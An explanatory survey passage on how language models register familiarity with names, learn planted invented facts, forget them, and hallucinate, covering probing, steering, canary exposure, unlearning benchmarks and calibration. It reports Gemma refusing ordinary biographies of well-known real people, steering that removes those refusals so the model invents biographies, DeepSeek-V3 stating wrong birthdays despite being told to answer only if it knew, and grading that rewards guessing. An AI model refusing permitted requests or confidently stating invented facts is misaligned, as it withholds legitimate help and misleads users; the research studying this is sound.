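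Before a model can recognise a name, it has to combine the name's tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found a trace of this process by training linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a known name, but not at most other tokens. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the model seems to overwrite the two separate words with a representation of the film series. Accuracy also dropped at the last token of ordinary words that span several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

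They turned this into a score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = (1 / (1 + 2n)) · [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ ± δ(t, i)]

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. The sum covers every position t in the sequence, with i equal to −2 and −1. Drops are added for tokens in the sequence and subtracted for tokens before it. A high score means that the sequence's tokens have become hard to recover while the text before them has not.

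An invented name should in theory show less erasure, because the model has no stored item to replace the pieces with. But Feucht and colleagues tested only known names, and they mention plausible fictional towns as an open case. When they used the erasure score to extract a vocabulary from 500 documents, it recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words with Llama-2-7b and about 0.1% with Llama-3-8b, so a low score is very weak evidence that a term is invented.

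### Estimating knowledge before the answer

The last token of a name can also help predict how well a model will answer questions about it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the text "This document describes" followed by a name. They took the hidden states at the end of the name from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model, rescaled and averaged them into a vector z, and trained weights θ for the score

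f(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·z))

The probe predicted the share of questions about a subject that the model answered correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and the final test used subjects that were not in the training set. Across six models, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. A similar probe predicted the share of true claims in biographies written by two of the models, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77.

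Wikipedia page views did much worse, with correlations of at most 0.32 for questions. These figures somewhat understate the relationship, because a few pages get enormous numbers of views, which weakens a linear correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views for biographies written by Vicuna 13B, the correlation reached 0.65, almost the same as the probe's 0.66. The probe was also ahead in every other test.

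Gottesman and Geva also converted the same hidden states into scores for each token in the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and the probe did equally well when trained on those scores. For Pythia 12B, high scores for "Senator" or "Players" raised the probe's estimate, while the tokens that lowered it were mostly fragments and abbreviations. The token scores therefore retain much of the information in the hidden states. Entropy loses it because entropy doesn't depend on which tokens have the high scores.

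The later layers can lose information too. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text about one subject at a time and then asked about other subjects. They selected 85 of these other subjects whose average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the probe's score had barely changed. When they copied each subject's hidden states from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between, average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original value. The facts were still in the model, but the later layers had kept them out of the answers. Because the 85 subjects were chosen for this mismatch, the experiment can't show how common it is.

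*Inside-Out* (2025) looks for a similar gap in models generally. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal scoring function ranks answers more accurately than any external one. In the three models tested, the internal method measured more knowledge than every external method, with an average relative gap of 40%.

A score for the whole subject may predict that a model will be right about Napoleon 55% of the time, but it can't predict whether the model has learned which military academy he attended.

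### Familiarity in degrees

One name may appear ten times in a model's training data and another ten thousand times, although known- and unknown-entity features suggest a simple division. In a second 2026 study, Brzezinka tested whether a familiarity score reflects these differences in frequency. The study covered 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided into ten groups by Polish Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. The real and invented names were well matched in token count.

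Brzezinka trained a linear probe to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, then ranked all the real names by the probe's score. The table gives the rank correlation between this score and page views, averaged over the four domains.

| Model family | Number of models | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, built for Polish | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM, further trained on Polish text | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
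| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Exposure to Polish text explains the pattern better than model size does. The Bielik model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.35, while the Qwen3 model with 14 billion reached only 0.11. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B scored 0.19 and 0.10, and the PLLuM models made by training them further on Polish scored 0.36 and 0.28. PLLuM's own instruction training may also have contributed to the increase.

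The probe learned from popular names, so its score depends partly on popularity. But Brzezinka trained it the same way for every model, so this can't explain the differences between families. When Brzezinka asked the question in English instead of Polish and left the names unchanged, the probe separated known from invented names almost as well, keeping at least 96% of its AUROC. On names that were new to the probe, it kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the Gemma models.

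The study also includes first-token entropy. The next table gives AUROCs for separating 80 invented names from 240 real ones of all popularity levels, using the largest model in each family.

| Measure | Bielik 11B | Gemma-4 12B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Activation spread | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
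| Linear probe | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

First-token entropy is a poor detector of invented names here. Qwen3 tended to be slightly more confident after invented names than after real ones, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.48. For Bielik 11B, the 0.65 is well below the 0.83 from the earlier comparison of famous and invented athletes. Much of the drop is probably because the real names now include many obscure ones, about which the model has learned little.

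The probe's advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks in the table, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of this exact distinction, whereas entropy involves no training. A classifier given only the letters of the names scored 0.79, so part of the probe's score could come from spelling. The probe still scored higher than that classifier in all four models, which neither entropy nor activation spread did.

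The probe had no such advantage in predicting whether the models' answers about real people and places were correct. Semantic entropy predicted this most consistently, scoring 0.76 to 0.81 in all four models, although the judge had counted most of Gemma's refusals as correct.

### Whether the model uses the information

A successful linear probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones using traces of their spelling that don't affect the model's answer.

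Brzezinka counted no refusals in 1,600 answers each from Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B, although the probe separated real from invented names well in all three. Only Gemma refused. It did so in 52% to 64% of answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of answers about cities. Post-training seems to have made Gemma cautious about biographies in particular.

Steering can test more directly whether the model uses this information, because it changes the information without changing the rest of the model. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B by subtracting the average activation for obscure and invented athletes from the average for well-known ones. Adding this direction at layer 30, with positive or negative strength α, changed how often the model refused.

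| Athletes | No steering | Towards "known", α = 8 | Towards "unknown", α = −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | Not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | Not reported |

The refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 0.73 to zero, and Gemma wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, and at high strength they turned the output into nonsense. The effect therefore doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

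The vector Brzezinka added was also fairly small. Its length relative to the hidden state was α/√3840, where α is the strength. That is 13% at a strength of 8 and 39% at 24, compared with about 200% in the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues. However, Brzezinka added it at every position, including while the model was writing its answer.

The result establishes that Gemma's later layers respond to this direction, but it is less certain that Gemma's ordinary refusals depend on it. Brzezinka tested the direction on the same 42 athletes per group used to define it, and the direction may mix familiarity with popularity or spelling. Among the well-known athletes, the seven that Gemma refused to describe tended to have low familiarity scores, with an AUROC of 0.96. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity hardly predicted which ones Gemma would refuse, but late-layer activations did.

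Brzezinka therefore computed a separate refusal direction at layer 44. It was nearly unrelated to the familiarity direction, and pushing against it reduced refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.36. A plausible reading is that the middle layers register familiarity and later layers combine it with other information, such as whether the question is about a person.

Neither steering study reports how the entropy of a factual prediction changed. One could measure this by adding the familiarity direction while a model completes a sentence about an invented footballer's birthplace. If the model became more confident of one city, the same internal signal would affect both refusals and next-token confidence. If only refusals changed, refusals and confidence would depend at least partly on different processes.

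## Teaching a model invented facts and watching its confidence

When a model's next-token distribution is flat after an obscure name, outsiders can rarely tell how often that name occurred in its training text. Wikipedia page views are only a rough substitute for that count. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an invented fact to the training text. For example, they could write a few sentences saying that Roman Lewandowicz was born in Gdańsk, train a model on them, and record the probability it assigns to "Gdańsk" as his birthplace after each repetition. They would then know how often and how recently the fact had appeared in training, and in what words. Because no other text contains the fact, a rise in that probability should measure learning.

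A rise in probability doesn't prove that the model learned the fact. The same sentences might teach it that texts of this kind mention Gdańsk, which would raise the probability for every Polish name. A sound experiment therefore also needs material that the researcher invented in the same way but kept out of the training text.

### Planted strings and exposure

An early version of this comparison used random numbers. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to know whether a model trained on private messages could give away something like a credit card number. They planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news and trained a small model that predicts one character at a time. Then they compared the probability of the planted number with that of every other nine-digit number in the same sentence. Their score is called exposure:

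exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of candidates, and the rank is the planted string's position when the candidates are sorted from most to least probable. With a billion candidates, log₂ |R| is about 29.9. A planted string at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits, one at rank 1,000 has 19.9 bits, and one in the middle of the list has 1 bit.

The formula comes from counting guesses. Guessing at random takes about |R|/2 attempts on average, while guessing in the order of the model's ranking takes as many attempts as the rank. The logarithm of the first number divided by the second is the exposure minus 1, and Carlini and colleagues drop the constant 1.

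The planted number was the most probable of the billion candidates. But the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, even though the planted number starts with 2. A tester who checked only the model's top token at that point would have concluded that the model had learned nothing. The next most probable candidates were mostly near copies of the planted number, such as 281265117, so the training had also raised the probability of similar strings.

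Exposure values are comparable only when the candidate sets have the same size. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so it can never score above 13.3 bits, however well the model has learned it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the formula to codes hidden in fine-tuning data, makes the same point. It compares likelihoods as well as generated text because a code can become slightly more probable long before the model produces it.

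In one run on a tenth of the news text, exposure reached 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch with the planted number, then drifted, sometimes downwards, until the next pass. With the full news collection, a single planted copy was enough for the small model to rank the number first by the end of training.

Results were very different for Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion model for email, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Carlini and colleagues planted random word sequences in its training data, each between 1 and 10,000 times. The sequences planted least often had no measurable effect on the model, and even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only about 10, which puts the sequence in the top thousandth of the candidates. Much of the difference probably comes from repetition, because the small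 model went through its few megabytes of text many times.

### Invented facts in ordinary pretraining

A random number can only be repeated, whereas a model that has learned a fact should also find it more probable in new wording. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested this on OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about invented things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences:

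- five copied from the passage
- five that paraphrase those sentences
- five that combine information from several parts of the passage

Chang and colleagues resumed pretraining OLMo from versions that had already processed about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. In one condition, they inserted the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps. In a second, nine of the ten insertions were paraphrases. In a third, they inserted the passage only once. They recorded the log probability of the correct ending after every step.

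The log probability rose soon after each insertion, then fell as training continued on other text. The rise was largest for copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. Inserting identical copies of a passage produced a bigger rise than inserting paraphrases, but the gain also faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the log probabilities were similar in both conditions.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share R of the total gain that was left t steps after the last peak. They call the decline a power law, but the formula they fit is logarithmic:

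change in R ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

By this formula, the model loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. For copied sentences in the middle version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the constant a was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with paraphrased ones.

The fitted line reaches zero after a finite time, and Chang and colleagues infer that a fact must recur within some maximum interval or the model's gains on it will never accumulate. This would explain why models learn so little about lower-league athletes, however long the training lasts. But the strict limit depends on extending the line beyond the measurements. Under a true power law, a little of each gain would always remain, so the model could still learn rare facts very slowly.

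The larger model gained more from each insertion than the 1-billion-parameter model. Versions with more pretraining gained no more than earlier ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that long training helps mainly because more facts appear often enough for the model to learn them, not because the model gets better at learning each one.

They did not examine the text the model generates, so we don't know at what point it would state an invented fact. A large gain in log probability can barely change the model's confidence. If the right answer goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001, its surprisal falls by 6.6 bits, but the top token stays the same and the entropy hardly changes. A test based on entropy may therefore miss what a model has learned about many obscure names.

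The content of the passages may account for part of the gain. One copied sentence ends with "Zorgon's leadership", and Zorgon's name occurs throughout that passage. A model that had learned only to associate the name with texts about Mars would also give this ending a higher probability.

### When a new fact leaks into other contexts

Leakage of this kind is common when a model trains intensively on one odd text. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, used 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords. The keywords are real words, but many of the texts put them in bizarre contexts. One text about hurricanes ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

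Sun and colleagues call this priming. For each text they took unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours, and averaged the ratio

P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

A score of 1 means no change on average. Because the score is a ratio, it can be large while the keyword stays unlikely. For example, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100.

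The keyword's probability in its text before training correlated more strongly with later priming than the seven other measurements taken at that stage. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 (a surprisal above 10 bits) tended to be followed by priming, while more predictable ones were followed by very little. The pattern held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 training steps between them. Priming was much weaker on prompts with a different theme.

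One possible explanation is that a surprising keyword needs a larger change to the model, which has more side effects. Priming did grow together with memorisation of the text during the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. Sun and colleagues say they still do not understand the mechanism.

They also wrote longer versions of the 48 texts that leaked most, leading up to the keyword in smaller steps to make it less surprising. This reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two model families. The result supports the idea that surprise contributes to priming, though the longer versions also differ from the originals in other ways. Extra wording alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because ordinary rewrites of the same texts reduced priming less.

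Confidence tests should include invented names that the model was not taught. If a model becomes sure that Lewandowicz was born in Gdańsk, the tester should check whether it has also become more confident that other invented Poles were born there.

### A population of invented people

The experiments so far add a few invented items to a model that has already learned a great deal. Researchers can also train a small model from scratch using only facts about invented people. The standard dataset comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who generated biographies of 100,000 people for *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted it in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) to track a model's knowledge during training.

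The usual population has about 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes. James Frida Zhu, for example, was born in Shanghai, studied statistics and lives in Cairo. The software chooses every attribute at random, independently of the name and of the other attributes. A name therefore gives no clue to the person's birthplace, whereas outside this population a surname like "Lewandowicz" suggests Poland.

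Each attribute has 25 sentence templates, all of which give the person's name before the answer. For each person, the model trains on 20 of the templates and is tested on the other five, so it can't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

Because the researchers set the probabilities themselves, they know the best possible prediction for someone the model has learned nothing about. It gives every possible answer the same probability, and its average surprisal is the entropy of the attribute. The following values come from the size of each list:

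| Attribute | Possible values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 16.2 bits |
| Birthplace | 800 | 9.6 bits |
| Current location | 800 | 9.6 bits |
| Company | 500 | 9.0 bits |
| University | 200 | 7.6 bits |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 bits |

The average surprisal is 9.8 bits, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. A model with a lower average must have learned something about particular people.

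Training went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned which answers are possible for each attribute, and its average surprisal fell to the baseline.
2. The surprisal then stayed at the baseline for a while. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. The surprisal fell below the baseline as the model learned which attributes belong to which person.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same order when they varied the learning rate, batch size, number of people and model size, and when they replaced attention with a different mechanism.

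During the plateau, the model has trained on biographies of these people but still predicts roughly the same distribution for all of them, so a comparison of seen and unseen names would find almost no difference. Equal confidence on a name and on unseen names therefore does not prove that the name was absent from the training text.

During the plateau, the model develops the attention patterns that combine the parts of a name and carry stored facts to the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch using attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Learning was slower with patterns from very early in training than with untrained ones, probably because the early model attended to words like "born" rather than to the name.

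### Confidence about people the model has never met

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on about 16,000 people whose biographies it never saw. The best prediction for these people is always the baseline distribution. The model matched it at first, then moved away from it shortly after the plateau, just as it began to learn about the people in its training text. It put more probability on particular wrong answers, and its average surprisal on the unseen people rose above that of the baseline.

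The excess over the baseline is the divergence D(p‖q) from the earlier calculation with rare Polish names, so it measures this overconfidence directly. Suppose the model gives one of the 800 cities a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly. The entropy of its prediction falls from 9.6 to 5.8 bits, which could be mistaken for knowledge. But for an unseen person, the favoured city is right only one time in 800, and the average surprisal rises from 9.6 to 10.6 bits.

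The model remained less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, with a lower average probability for the top token and higher entropy. A test with invented names is meant to detect this difference, and in this experiment there is no doubt about which names are new. But the reported results are averages over large groups, so they do not show how reliably confidence would identify a single unseen person.

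This overconfidence is compatible with the earlier argument that training favours a fallback to typical answers for unfamiliar names, if the model does not distinguish new names from those in its training data. The names in this experiment combine 900 first and middle names with 1,000 surnames, and each surname belongs to about 64 people in the training population. Every part of an unseen person's name therefore also appears in the names of people in the training data. The model may respond to "James Frida Li" partly as if it were one of those similar names, which is the same risk as with "Lewandowicz" and "Lewandowski". Zucchet and colleagues do not determine which people in the training data influence a given wrong answer.

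The training text could also be responsible. With the usual settings, the model sees about 32 biographies of each person, so it rarely has to predict facts about a name it cannot learn. Ordinary text contains many people who appear only once, which should discourage confident guesses. However, when Zucchet and colleagues added people gradually during training, so that new names kept arriving, confidence on unseen people hardly changed, which counts against this explanation.

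### Famous people, newcomers and forgetting

When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter. The model seems to learn from the frequent names how to recall facts, and then apply the same method to the rest. But too much imbalance slowed the final stage, because some people then appeared too rarely.

A training schedule can combine the advantages by starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later. With about 128,000 people, this gave an accuracy of 94.9%. Training on only 83,000 of them would have given an accuracy of at most about 63% for the whole population.

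Teaching the model about new people after training was much harder. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on them, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original population and learned almost nothing about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the new text helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the damage probably occurred in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores the associations. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network without attention.

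The collapse did not occur when they fine-tuned on people who were already in the model's training data. In one test, a model was right about roughly half of the people who appeared less often in that data, and further training on them raised this to nearly 70%. Someone who fine-tunes a model on new names should therefore measure its confidence on the old ones again, since a flat distribution after a famous name may mean that the model has lost a fact it once had.

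Invented people are also useful for testing methods that make a model forget, which a company might need when it has to remove someone's data. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The tester fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, applies a method meant to erase some of them, and compares the result with a model that never trained on the erased ones. This comparison is rarely possible for real people, because it would require retraining the model from scratch without their data.

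TOFU's probability measure takes the probability of the correct answer and corrects for its length by raising it to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. The truth ratio compares wrong answers with a paraphrase of the correct one:

truth ratio = average length-corrected probability of the wrong answers / length-corrected probability of the paraphrase

If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.2 and the paraphrase of the true answer has 0.6, the ratio is 0.33, and the model still assigns the true answer a higher probability. If both are 0.2, the ratio is 1. A model that was never trained on the invented authors may not score exactly 1, because a wrong answer can be more plausible than the true one, so that model's score is a better standard than any fixed number.

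These measures cover only the model's answers to particular questions. A method could suppress an answer but leave the fact in the model, as in Gottesman and Geva's experiment with Llama 2, where copying activations past the later layers restored lost answers. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may also be easier to erase than facts that appeared throughout pretraining.

### Giving content to a single new word

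These experiments all change large parts of the model, so a new fact can disturb old ones. Neologism learning avoids this by training only the embedding of one new word, the list of numbers that represents the word as input. Any change in the model's predictions after the new word must then come from that embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added such words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small assistant from Google.

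The new word starts with the embedding of an unrelated ordinary word, such as "accurate". Each training example contains a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word describes, and a response that fits. For one word, all the responses were a single sentence long. Training adjusts the embedding until these responses become more probable than the model's usual ones.

Hewitt and colleagues taught a model words for seven concepts, using 2,100 training examples for each. They then measured how far each word moved the model's answers from its usual ones toward the training examples. On average, the words closed 92% of that gap. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98%, shortening answers from about 43 sentences to 2. The word for long answers closed only 36%.

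The model could also describe some of the new words, although its training data didn't define them. When asked for synonyms of the word that stood for single-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" had looked like an error.

Such descriptions can miss much of how the word affects the model's predictions. Longer descriptions, used in place of the word, closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single synonym closed 39%. One word, which made the model use "like" very often, closed 103% of the gap, while its description closed only 32%. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of the same research, says that the conditions under which models can describe new words remain unknown.

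The method has not yet been used to study confidence. The new words stand for styles of answering rather than people or enzymes, and the evaluations score the answers rather than the entropy of the model's predictions. The model cannot produce the new words, so their surprisal can't be measured. But a tester could train an embedding on facts about one invented person and compare the entropy of a birthplace prediction before and after training. Some of the trained embeddings were unusually large, which is a reason to check that the new word otherwise behaves like an ordinary name.

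### From small trainings to large models

The results most likely to hold for large models are that probability rises after each exposure and then falls. Carlini and colleagues saw both effects in a model with 600,000 parameters, and Chang and colleagues saw them in one with 7 billion during nearly normal pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues found faster forgetting than Chang and colleagues did, probably because their training text changed more abruptly.

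The number of exposures a model needs in a small fine-tuning run does not carry over to pretraining. Sun and colleagues' text made up an eighth of every eight-example batch for 20 to 40 steps. In the OLMo experiment, each passage was one of 2,048 sequences in a batch. Three exposures may therefore be enough to cause leakage in a small fine-tuning run but have no visible effect in pretraining.

The overconfidence about unseen people is harder to generalize, because Zucchet and colleagues used models with 44 million to 400 million parameters, trained only on biographies, and the invented names always consisted of familiar parts. In Brzezinka's second study, which used much bigger models, first-token entropy was a poor detector of invented names. Similar overconfidence could be one reason, but the study does not confirm this because many of the real names were obscure.

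A direct test would add biographies of invented people to the pretraining data of an open model like OLMo, leave out a matched group, and measure the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on the same birthplace prompt for both groups as training continued. Chang and colleagues have already developed most of the method, but they tracked only the probability of the correct answer.

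## When a probability can be taken at face value

Zucchet and colleagues could detect overconfidence about unseen people because they knew the best possible prediction. Nobody knows the best prediction for an ordinary model, so testers instead compare the model's probabilities with how often its answers are right. The model is calibrated if the two agree. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

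The usual measure of disagreement is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence. In each bin Bₘ, the tester compares the share of correct answers, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence, conf(Bₘ), and then averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model names the birthplaces of ten athletes. Five answers have a confidence of 0.9, and three are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.2, and one is right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.15.

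A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.4, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is only 0.5. Conversely, halving every confidence can ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC.

ECE also depends on which questions the tester pools. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 each, getting all 90 about famous people right and all ten about invented people wrong. The ECE over the 100 questions is zero, but over the ten about invented people it is 0.9. A low ECE on an ordinary benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's probabilities are calibrated after an invented term.

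### Text, truth and existence

A next-token probability directly estimates only how a text will continue. After "Robert Lewandowski was born in", a model has to divide its probability among "Warsaw", "Poland", "August" and "1988". All four are true continuations, so a low probability for "Warsaw" does not necessarily mean that the model has failed to learn his birthplace.

To estimate how likely an answer is to be true, the tester has to narrow the prompt until only one kind of answer fits, then add up the probabilities of the different ways to write the same answer. The sum is still a prediction about text, so a model that predicts text well will give a false claim a high probability if many documents repeat it.

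No entry in the next-token distribution gives the probability that a term exists. In the earlier example, the 0.95 for "Polish" does not mean there is a 95% chance that Roman Lewandowicz is a real Pole.

To find out whether a model treats a term as real, a tester has to ask whether it exists, or at least offer a reply for unknown terms. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names in Latin form, using a prompt that allowed them to reply "NA" if they did not know the species. The models replied "NA" in 66% of about 11,400 answers and assigned the nonexistent species to a category in nearly all the others. The rate of "NA" replies ranged from 8% for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to 99.5% for GPT-5-nano. These rates are based on counts of answers, not next-token probabilities, and a high rate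 is useful only if the same model does not also reply "NA" for real species it has learned about.

### When no answer is right

Suppose a model has to give the day and month of birth of Roman Lewandowicz, an invented person. Leaving out 29 February, there are 365 possible dates. If the model gives each one the same probability, 1/365 or about 0.27%, the entropy is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Over many such invented people, its accuracy is zero and its average confidence is 0.0027, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.0027. The model is therefore almost perfectly calibrated even though every date it produces is wrong.

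A model that puts 30% on one date for each invented person has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. Entropy is a poor guide to this error because, if the model spreads the other 70% evenly over the remaining dates, the entropy is still 6.8 bits, which looks like considerable uncertainty.

Perfect calibration on invented people requires a probability of zero for every date, so the model must put its probability elsewhere, such as on "I don't know". But it may be unable to distinguish an invented person from a real one it has learned nothing about. If half of such names belong to real people, the best it can do is spread half its probability across the dates, about 0.14% each, and put the other half on a reply that fits the invented people.

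A date looks equally definite to readers whether the model gave it a probability of 0.27% or 30%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Why a calibrated base model makes false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors follow from ordinary pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors at all. The argument reduces writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them:

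1. Take a set of plausible texts. Some are valid (V) and the rest are errors (E). The training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set up a yes-or-no test. Half the examples come from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each one as valid or not.
3. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
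4. A model that does badly on the test must also generate errors, because it gives too much probability to some of them or too little to valid texts.

The exact relation is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its error rate on the yes-or-no test. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

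The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that falls there. Pretraining should make δ small, because if the two amounts differed, the model could lower its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A small δ doesn't require much knowledge, though, since a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

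A good model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no model can recognise the right date for a person whose birthday was missing from its training text. A calibrated model will therefore produce false birthdays at a rate that depends on how many birthdays were missing from that text.

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a model's training data, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often they will come up. Suppose someone has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of training facts that occur exactly once indicates how often the model will encounter a fact that wasn't in its training data. The model may have learned the facts that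 occur once perfectly well, since the estimate uses them only to gauge how common unseen facts are.

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of the N training examples whose question occurs only once with an answer, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples about birthdays and an sr of 0.20, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 0.18 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.90 and the bound is useless. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to sr, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for models without prompts or "I don't know" replies.

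The bound assumes that each question has a correct answer, so it does not cover invented people. But if unfamiliar names in a base model's training text usually come with a date, the model will tend to supply one for invented people too.

This argument uses an unusual sense of calibration, in which δ compares the model with its training text rather than with the truth. If a model says "I don't know" whenever a name is unfamiliar, but the training text would have given a date, its replies are all acceptable but its δ is large. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, therefore concludes that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. That is compatible with wanting an assistant to be right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, which is calibration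 against the truth.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because of how benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing then scores better on average than abstaining, even for a random birthday, where p is 0.27%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so they may favour models that guess.

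The proposed remedy is to tell the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced the number of wrong answers but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the same method raised the scores of all four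 models at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

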